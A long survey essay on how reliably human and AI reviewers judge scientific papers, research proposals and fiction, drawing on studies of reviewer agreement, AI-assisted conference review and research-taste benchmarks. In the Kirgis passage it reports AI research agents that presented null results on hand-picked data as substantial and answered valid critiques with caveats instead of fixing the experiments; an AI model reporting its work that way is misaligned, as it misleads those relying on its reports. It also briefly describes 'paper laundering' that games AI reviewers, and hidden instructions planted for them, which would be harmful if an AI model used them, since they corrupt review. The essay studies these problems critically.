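### The case for disagreement

Some researchers see low agreement as a strength. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar, who thought too much agreement shows that editors chose reviewers who are too alike. They also quote Langfeldt, who argues that a panel may disagree because it represents many views of what good research is. An editor might, for example, ask a statistician and a surgeon to review the same trial because they will notice different things.

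Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, attribute much of the disagreement among grant reviewers to their weighing criteria such as originality and feasibility differently. The essay readers of 1961 differed in much the same way. Sandström and Thelwall add that low agreement among experts limits how closely any other judge, including an AI model, can be expected to match them.

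Diverse reviewers protect unusual work only if someone acts on their disagreement. Suppose one paper gets scores of 9, 4 and 4, and another gets 6, 6 and 6. The first may contain a bold idea that one expert understood, but its average is 5.7, below the second paper's 6. An editor who relies on averages would reject it and gain little from choosing reviewers with different views.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones. When every committee shares the same prejudice, a paper that offends it will be rejected everywhere. But if a quarter of committees would accept the paper, it has a 58 percent chance of at least one acceptance in three independent attempts. The same is true of a bad paper that a quarter of committees would accept, and every new attempt takes more of reviewers' time. Varied mistakes also protect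 grant applicants less, because there may be only one suitable funder.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but think there can be too much of it. They argue that if different reviewers would probably have reversed a funding decision, the choice of reviewers mattered more than the proposal. This is a problem even when every reviewer had good reasons for their score.

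Cortes and Lawrence propose that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the organisers decide how to combine the scores. Reviewers might still disagree about how original a paper is, but they would no longer each decide how much originality should count.

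## Scientific peer review by AI models

Matching one committee's decisions is a poor test of an AI reviewer, because a second NeurIPS committee would have replaced about half of the papers the first accepted. Researchers have instead asked people which reviews they prefer, compared AI scores with those of several human reviewers, and had experts check individual criticisms. Their conclusions range from the claim that AI outperforms the best human reviewers to the view that it should not write reviews at all.

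### Which reviews people prefer

The largest trial took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

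The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated human and AI reviews on nine measures using a scale from −2 to 2. In the 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored better on six measures, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three: respondents thought they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

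Respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to answer. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews. This could bias the comparison if authors resent human reviewers who may have contributed to their papers' rejection. Committee members also favored the AI reviews, but less strongly.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) hid the source of each review and compared AI reviews with much stronger human ones. They used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write long, constructive reviews before authors submit to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts. Another company's model, GPT-5.5, then compared the two reviews of each paper, overall and in up to seven areas such as methods, framing and sources. A review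 won only if GPT-5.5 chose it regardless of which review came first.

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one every time. Three former journal editors each judged the same ten pairs without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did.

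*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes two other comparisons from 2026 with conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 manuscripts raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

A preference for AI reviews is good evidence that readers find them useful, but weaker evidence that they are useful, because a thorough review can lead an author to fix things that don't matter. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision, which would settle the question. Their results also don't show which papers a journal should publish.

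### How closely AI scores match human scores

For that decision, researchers usually compare an AI model's scores with those of human reviewers, so they first need to know how closely human reviewers agree with one another. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a study mainly about AI-generated hypotheses. They took pairs of papers from the same conference and ranked each pair twice, using a different reviewer's score for each paper the second time. The two rankings matched 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

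If scores follow a bell curve, reviewers whose scores have a correlation of r will rank a pair the same way with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement rate of 61 percent implies a correlation of about 0.34, the same as the average that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers. As with essay grades, any other judge's correlation with a single reviewer can be no higher than the square root of this figure, 0.58. Even a model that perfectly measured what reviewers' judgments of quality have in common would match one reviewer's ranking only 70 percent of the time, so a perfect judge and an ordinary one would get fairly similar results on this test. It is better to compare the model with the average of several reviewers' scores.

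Agreement with human reviewers depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared models on the same 50 papers from ICLR, another machine learning conference. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while another's had a correlation of −0.01. Instructions mostly affect how generous the scores are. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), one Gemini model gave 120 papers an average score of 7.7 with standard instructions and 6.5 with strict ones, compared with 4.8 from human reviewers. The correlation between its ranking of the papers and the human ranking rose only from 0.45 to 0.46 with the strict instructions.

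This variation may explain why two of the main studies disagree. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) tested up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, and found that individual models agreed with human reviewers as much as human reviewers agreed with each other.

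### Panels that share their mistakes

Even if one model is about as good as one person, eight models may not be as good as eight people. Mueller and colleagues found that eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose every reviewer, human or AI, is equally accurate alone, with errors that have a variance of 1. Part of each error is shared by everyone in the group. For instance, all the models might overrate papers with many experiments. The rest is the reviewer's own. Let the shared part be 0.10 for people and 0.35 for models, which makes the models' errors 3.5 times as correlated. Averaging n reviewers divides their own errors by n but leaves the shared part alone:

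variance of the average = shared part + (1 − shared part) / n

| Reviewers in the panel | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Eight models do slightly worse than three people. Four people would have a variance of 0.33, which no number of these models could match.

This also explains why *ReviewerToo* (2025) could find that groups of AI reviewers consistently beat single ones. Groups also beat single reviewers in this example, but most of the gain comes from the first few reviewers.

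Choosing models from different companies is of limited help because they often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. (Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time.) Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their combined votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

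Discussion among AI reviewers does not make up for their lack of independence. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models in Mueller and colleagues' study read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Carnes and Pier found much the same in panels of human grant reviewers. Nine AI models also acted as the senior researcher who makes the final decision. When given AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers, compared with 5.8 percent when given the human reviews. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those human reviews.

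Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. No remedy both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

All these results count disagreement with human opinion as an error, but the human opinion may sometimes be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 confident mistakes that one AI judge had made on tasks such as grading essays and rating conversations. Three other models each repeated at least 80 of them. But 72 of the mistakes were on tasks with several human raters per item, and the raters had been unanimous on only 10 of those, so many of the supposed mistakes may have been defensible. Similarly, if eight AI reviewers all like a paper that the committee rejected, they may share a blind spot, or they may have noticed something the committee missed. We can't tell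 which from their agreement, since models with similar training would probably agree in both cases.

### Checking one criticism at a time

Experts can judge a review more accurately by checking whether each criticism in it is correct. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. A scientist from the relevant field judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

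| | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were significant. Only GPT-5.2's lead on all three tests combined was large enough to rule out chance.

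That lead partly reflects the instructions. Kim and colleagues limited each model to five criticisms and regard this as a handicap, but a reviewer with that limit will probably leave out minor points such as typos. Human reviewers had no limit and made about nine criticisms each. In total, the best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. Authors would therefore prefer the human review if they want as many useful comments as possible, and GPT-5.2's if they want to spend little time reading poor ones.

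Some of the models' mistakes are easier to confirm than others. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it, so anyone with the manuscript can confirm the mistake. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal. That verdict depends on accepting the field's custom, which an outsider might reasonably question.

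The experts did not always agree either. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because they rated most criticisms as correct. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to such lopsided ratings, and its value was 0.82. The experts agreed on significance, which had three possible ratings, 59.9 percent of the time.

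Kim and colleagues found that AI made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, while King and Worthington found that it made far fewer incorrect claims than well-paid experts. Differences between the studies may explain this apparent contradiction. King and Worthington used a newer Claude model and gave it a single manuscript. Kim and colleagues gave models a folder that could include supplementary files and code, and the models sometimes lost track of what they had read. Their experts also chose the best reviewer after rating everyone's criticisms, so the choice favoured reviewers whose criticisms they had just accepted. The accuracy of the three models in Kim and colleagues' study was somewhere in the middle of the range for all human reviewers. Newer models may well do better, but nobody has evaluated the same reviews with both studies' methods.

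The Nature study also found that AI reviewers repeated one another more than human reviewers did. A criticism picked from one AI review matched a criticism picked from another AI review of the same paper 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviews. This measure exaggerates the gap because the AI reviews made fewer points. If two reviewers share three points, their criticisms match 3/16 of the time, or 19 percent, when each makes four points, but 3/81 of the time, or 4 percent, when each makes nine. The models still overlapped more, since three shared points are most of a list of four but only a third of a list of nine.

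A single AI reviewer, however, covered 27 percent of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did (26 percent). In Mueller and colleagues' study, all eight models together missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, so they found more than half. The 26 percent figure suggests that one more human reviewer might have found far fewer. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different papers and different ways of matching criticisms.

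Researchers can test AI reviewers without comparing them to human opinions by planting errors in papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. At AAAI-26, the organisers' system found 64 percent of 783 planted errors, compared with 43 percent for a model that wrote a review from a single prompt. The organisers' system did worst on flaws in a paper's significance. Its stage devoted to significance found 53 percent of them, but the final review reported 45 percent.

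Adding more models helped much more with finding errors than it did with scores, because an error counts as found even if only one model finds it. However, someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. Litvak did not count the false alarms, and a system could catch nearly every wrong number in a paper by questioning every number.

Detection rates also depend on what counts as catching an error. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) gave six models papers in which a figure contradicted the text. Five of them mentioned the flawed part in 55 percent of their reviews but identified the contradiction in under 1 percent. A reader comparing two reviews might give credit for the mention. Some models find little by any count. Two older open models found only 12 percent of 145 planted errors, and 22 percent when told to verify the paper's claims, according to Alharbi (2026), in *Do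 large language models scrutinise what they review?*

### Repeating a review and rewriting a paper

An AI reviewer can score papers consistently and still disagree widely with other AI reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several models reviewed the same 150 papers more than once. Two reviews of a paper by the same model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model. But the most generous reviewers rated 99 percent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while the strictest rated only 7 percent that high. ICLR accepted 27.4 percent of its submissions that year. If a conference used one of these models, a paper's rating could depend more on which model the conference chose than on the paper itself.

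AI reviewers' consistency also helps authors who want to influence the score. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked it to rewrite the paper. No human checked the result. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points without any new experiments. Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering". It breaks no current rules, although most conferences forbid hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the text.

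Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a paper clearer and human reviewers also seem to reward clear writing. The experiment would be more informative if human experts had scored both versions. A rise of 0.45 points is no bigger than the difference between two reviews by some models, so it would often be hard to notice in a single paper. But across thousands of submissions, it would favour authors who rewrite their papers this way.

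Baumann and colleagues also object that AI reviews are too alike. On a measure of shared language and meaning, GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37 percent more similar to each other than human reviews were. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22 percent of papers. The comparison is between one model and many people, and a person who reviewed dozens of papers would probably repeat phrases too. But a conference that relied on one model would in effect have the same reviewer for every paper.

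Conferences have responded with rules about reviewers' use of AI. ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, tried two policies. One allowed reviewers to use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, and the other banned such use. The conference used hidden marks in the PDFs to detect violations of the ban in about 1 percent of reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

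Turner describes a more open arrangement suggested by King and Worthington. A journal would publish its official review prompt, and authors would revise their papers against it, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would also get a second AI review from a private prompt and call in people for hard cases. Authors would get quick feedback, but they would also be optimising their papers for a known reviewer. The private prompt offers some protection against this, but it would offer less if the second model missed the same problems as the first, because a paper tuned to do well with one would then tend to do well with the other.

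## Choosing which research to pursue

Someone choosing a research project has to judge it from a plan, before there are any results to check. Researchers call skill at this "research taste", which includes both picking a question and designing experiments to answer it. Good taste saves time and money, because a poor project can take months to fail. AI models can now write far more proposals than anyone could carry out, so choosing among them has become a larger part of the work.

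*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same proposals for AI safety experiments as experienced researchers do. Many conclusions in AI safety cannot yet be checked because they concern AI systems that do not exist.

### Four researchers for every question

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well in tests but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, which left 45.

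Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, in batches of four, and an AI grader kept the best of each batch. A model rated how closely the remaining 20 resembled the human-written proposals, as a rough measure of quality. With some human guidance, an AI agent chose three varied and highly rated proposals per question. This gave 135 proposals, each about 250 words long after polishing.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four worked on each question, at first alone. They scored every proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs never conferred, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

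| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. An agreement rate of 53 percent implies a correlation of only about 0.09, by the same formula that converted conference reviewers' 61 percent agreement into a correlation of 0.34. The proposals were short and had no results. They had also all passed the same AI graders, which probably removed the worst ones and made the rest harder to tell apart.

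Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent through discussion and filtering combined. With discussion alone, agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53 to 49 percent. The 68 percent figure covers only confident verdicts after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Among confident verdicts, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, but each stage had only 60 to 70 such comparisons, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

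The recorded discussions suggest some reasons why the researchers disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. About a third came from problems that more care or reading could fix: one researcher had misread the proposal (17 percent), one did not know of relevant earlier work (9 percent), or both found the text confusing (6 percent). In 23 percent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment could settle many of these. In another 21 percent, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, which an experiment would not settle.

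### Keeping only the clear cases

Researchers' preferences can't serve as a test's answer key if other researchers endorse them only half the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both verdicts and scored the proposals at least two points apart. To get enough pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the total to 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the original 135 proposals.

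They estimate that other researchers agree with the answer key on 77 percent of these pairs. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so they compared a score for each proposal from the pair of researchers who had not talked to the first researcher to see which was higher. The two scores could come from different people, one harsher than the other, so this method probably understates agreement. The estimate also depends on which pairs the limit removed, and could have been from 70 to 82 percent.

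Filtering out close pairs can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose that in 30 of 100 pairs of proposals, one is clearly better, and researchers agree on those 90 percent of the time. The other 70 pairs are so close that researchers agree only 50 percent of the time. Overall agreement is 62 percent, but it rises to 90 percent if we drop the close pairs.

Baig and colleagues did not choose pairs based on whether other researchers agreed, so the 77 percent is a real finding. Researchers who feel sure and see a large difference are usually right about what their colleagues will prefer. But the benchmark leaves out the cases where the standard is least clear. A research manager choosing the last project to fund will mostly face such cases, and a high score on TASTE would be little evidence of how well a model handles them.

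The answer key also depends heavily on one person, whose preferences determine 38 of the 92 answers. Other researchers broadly endorse those preferences, but all ten came from two organisations in the same small field and may share assumptions that safety researchers elsewhere would reject.

### Nineteen models and a coin

Although the benchmark keeps the clearest cases, the best of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the answer key on only 60 percent of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59 percent, Opus 5 scored 51, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41.

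With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means very little. The models averaged 52 percent. If 19 people each tossed a coin for every pair, we would expect them to average 50 percent and the luckiest to score about 60.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it used more computation to reason, and it reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, it scored only 31 percent. The models seem to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although judges were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these 18 pairs.

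The models may also have weighed the proposals' qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. When asked which proposal was more important, the models gave answers that correlated with their own preferences but hardly at all with the researchers'. The models could apparently recognise the novelty that researchers liked, but gave it little weight. If so, some of their errors are disagreements about what makes a project worth doing, much like those between the researchers.

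Skill at other work does not seem to carry over to this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The researchers may have had too little time. They spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each set of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. With a day to read the earlier literature, they might have reversed some of their preferences, which would change the answer key. The comparison with models is also uneven, because the researchers could discuss a proposal with a colleague before settling on a score. The results show that models match hurried experts' preferences less well than other hurried experts do, but not that models have worse taste.

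Short reviews can also make AI-written proposals look as good as human ones. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred AI-written proposals about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. This could happen if the proposals were equally good or if the researchers could not tell which were better. Baig and colleagues had also entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's real selection in December 2025, without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last. None of the selectors noticed that AI had written them.

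### Citations and soundness scores

Other benchmarks use existing records instead of collecting new opinions. For *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and two co-authors took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations. An AI model summarised each paper's idea without its results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the researchers checked whether the resulting ranking matched the citation ranking.

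Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. They did no better when told that only citations mattered, so a difference in values can't explain the failure. But the test used only 38 papers, so a model that guessed would often get a correlation as high as 0.16 or as low as −0.16, which makes a weak ability hard to detect. Nobody tested human researchers, who may do just as badly.

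Mahajan and colleagues call citation speed a flawed measure. A famous author or a large computing budget can attract citations to an ordinary idea. A study showing that a popular method doesn't work might save other researchers months and still get few citations. Peer reviewers' scores barely predicted citations among accepted NeurIPS papers, so a model that predicted citations well would not have learned to judge papers as reviewers do. The sample also included only published papers with at least 20 citations, so the study couldn't test whether models recognise ideas that fail.

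In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a more limited question, whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference, whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty. They kept papers on which confident reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results. The final set had 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

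The 12 models in the study approved far too many proposals, accepting on average 91.8 percent of the sound ones and 74.0 percent of the unsound ones. When the researchers told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they accepted only 19.9 percent of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2 percent of the sound ones. The strict prompt made the models harsher but, on average, no better at telling the two groups apart. If half of all proposals were unsound, the average model would be right 59 percent of the time with the first prompt and 58 percent with the strict one. The strict prompt's effect varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 improving and GPT-5.4 rejecting everything.

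These labels come from conference reviewers who had read the whole paper, so disappointing results may have led them to mark down a plan that had looked reasonable in advance. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of those the researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so their labels also reflect some personal opinion.

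Soundness is also only part of what makes a project worth choosing. This test would favor a careful experiment on a question nobody needs answered over a loosely planned study of an important one, even if a colleague could fix the plan in an afternoon. Like TASTE, the benchmark also leaves out the unclear cases in the middle, where a funder would most want help.

### The same ideas before and after the work

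A judge that matched expert opinion perfectly would still be of limited use if expert opinion doesn't predict which projects succeed. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested this in two stages. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas, or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', though perhaps slightly less feasible.

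In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from a model and some from experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. This erased the lead the model's ideas had held before they were carried out, and on many measures the experts' ideas now scored higher. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this decline after implementation among the general weaknesses of AI-generated ideas.

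Part of the decline may come from how the system picked its ideas. It generated thousands of candidates on each topic and kept those that an AI ranker preferred. Suppose an idea's appeal is the sum of its real merit and an unrelated surface attractiveness, and both vary equally between ideas. If we pick the most appealing of 100 such ideas, on average only half of its advantage over a typical idea will be real merit. The other half will disappear once somebody carries out the idea. An expert who submits one idea has not put it through the same selection, so it should lose less of its appeal.

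The final scores are still opinions, but reviewers of the finished projects could see whether a method had worked, which reviewers of the original ideas had to guess. The same person might therefore score an idea high at first and low later without changing their view of what good research is.

### Predicting which experiment will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used outcomes that don't depend on opinion. They presented two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety restrictions, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from published experiments, so the task is crisp, although checking an answer from scratch would mean running both experiments.

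On pairs from natural language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 other pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It was right 64.4 percent of the time on the natural language processing pairs and 77 percent of the time on the full test set of 1,585 pairs from several fields. Without this training, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even with the same search tool.

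This result suggests that expert preferences are a weak standard for one part of research taste, predicting how experiments will turn out. Almost a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE were about such predictions, and experts may be poor at making them. A model trained to match their preferences would learn their mistakes, whereas Wen and colleagues' model learned from outcomes. But such outcomes exist only when two methods are compared on the same measure, and they can't show whether the measure was worth improving. The trained model was also less accurate on unpublished ideas, at 63.6 percent.

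AI models have since become very good at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight problems typical of AI research. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that coding skill did not affect the comparison. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5, though the factor could have been as small as 1.15 or as large as 4.37.

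*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science between designing studies and choosing questions. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TasteVal*, a model can learn from each experiment whether it is making progress because the problem comes with a score, but researchers have no comparable measure of whether one question matters more than another.

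### When the original authors grade the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

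The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the failure to find an effect as a substantial result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

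Poor feedback does not seem to have been the main problem. The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the experiments. A reviewer that finds real faults is little help if the agent can't tell which ones require starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent made nearly all the same mistakes.

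The original authors were unusually well qualified to grade these papers because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. With only two projects, we also can't tell how often agents would fail on others. Kirgis and colleagues have released materials from the experiments so that other experts can judge the work.

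## Fiction: whether recognising good writing is easier than producing it

Fiction looks like one of the clearest cases where judging is easier than producing, because many more people can enjoy a good story than can write one. But no later experiment will show that a story was good, so measuring how much easier judging is means deciding whose judgment counts. Groups of readers have given opposite verdicts on the same prose.

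### Why judging might be easier, and why it might not

The main argument that fiction is easier to judge than to write is that writing requires a search, while judging requires only a comparison. Someone writing a 500-word story makes hundreds of choices that have to work together, and a new ending may spoil the opening. A reader comparing two finished stories only has to choose one. Writers use this difference when they draft ten openings and keep the best, and developers do something similar when they train models on judges' verdicts.

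Recognition is also usually easier than recall. Someone who can't remember a name can often pick it from a list. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the same pattern in language models. They taught models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The models could recognise a true statement before they could answer the matching question unaided, and they retained recognition better than recall during later training on other facts. With enough exposure to a fact, the gap between the two usually closed.

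One argument against recognition being easier is that a judge may reward whatever is easiest to notice, such as smooth sentences. A judge may also lack the skill to see a subtle fault. If a nine-year-old narrates a story in words only an adult would use, a reader who can't judge narrative voice won't notice, and would probably make the same mistake when writing.

Recognition can also be mere familiarity. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as true. A reader might similarly mistake a familiar kind of story for a good one.

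Davidson and colleagues distinguish the factual gap, between recognising a fact and recalling it, from a computational gap, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in the subset sum problem. Fiction has a small computational gap. Making every clue in a detective story fit the solution is laborious, but any reader can confirm a contradiction once someone points it out, such as the butler being in two rooms at once. However, a consistent story can still be dull, and readers have no rule for deciding whether a story is good.

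They therefore put such cases in a third class, the aesthetic gap. Their example is that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone reproduce it. But most readers already know Shakespeare's reputation, which weakens the example. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how much such knowledge matters by showing 556 people and 13 AI models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside versions by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. Both people and models favoured writing they believed was human, so a fair test of recognition has to hide the author's identity.

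### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure any advantage of judging over writing within a single model. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. In one story, the narrator goes adventuring with a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary that placed the story in a medieval kingdom missed this.

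The models learned to write summaries of such texts (generation), decide whether a summary had a flaw (discrimination), and describe the flaw (critique).

To compare these abilities, Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries that each one yields. The score for generating, G, is the average quality of a single summary. For discriminating, the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed, and D is the average quality of those it keeps. For critiquing, the model criticises both summaries, people judge whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the summary with the less serious flaw is kept for the score C. The gaps are simple differences:

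GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

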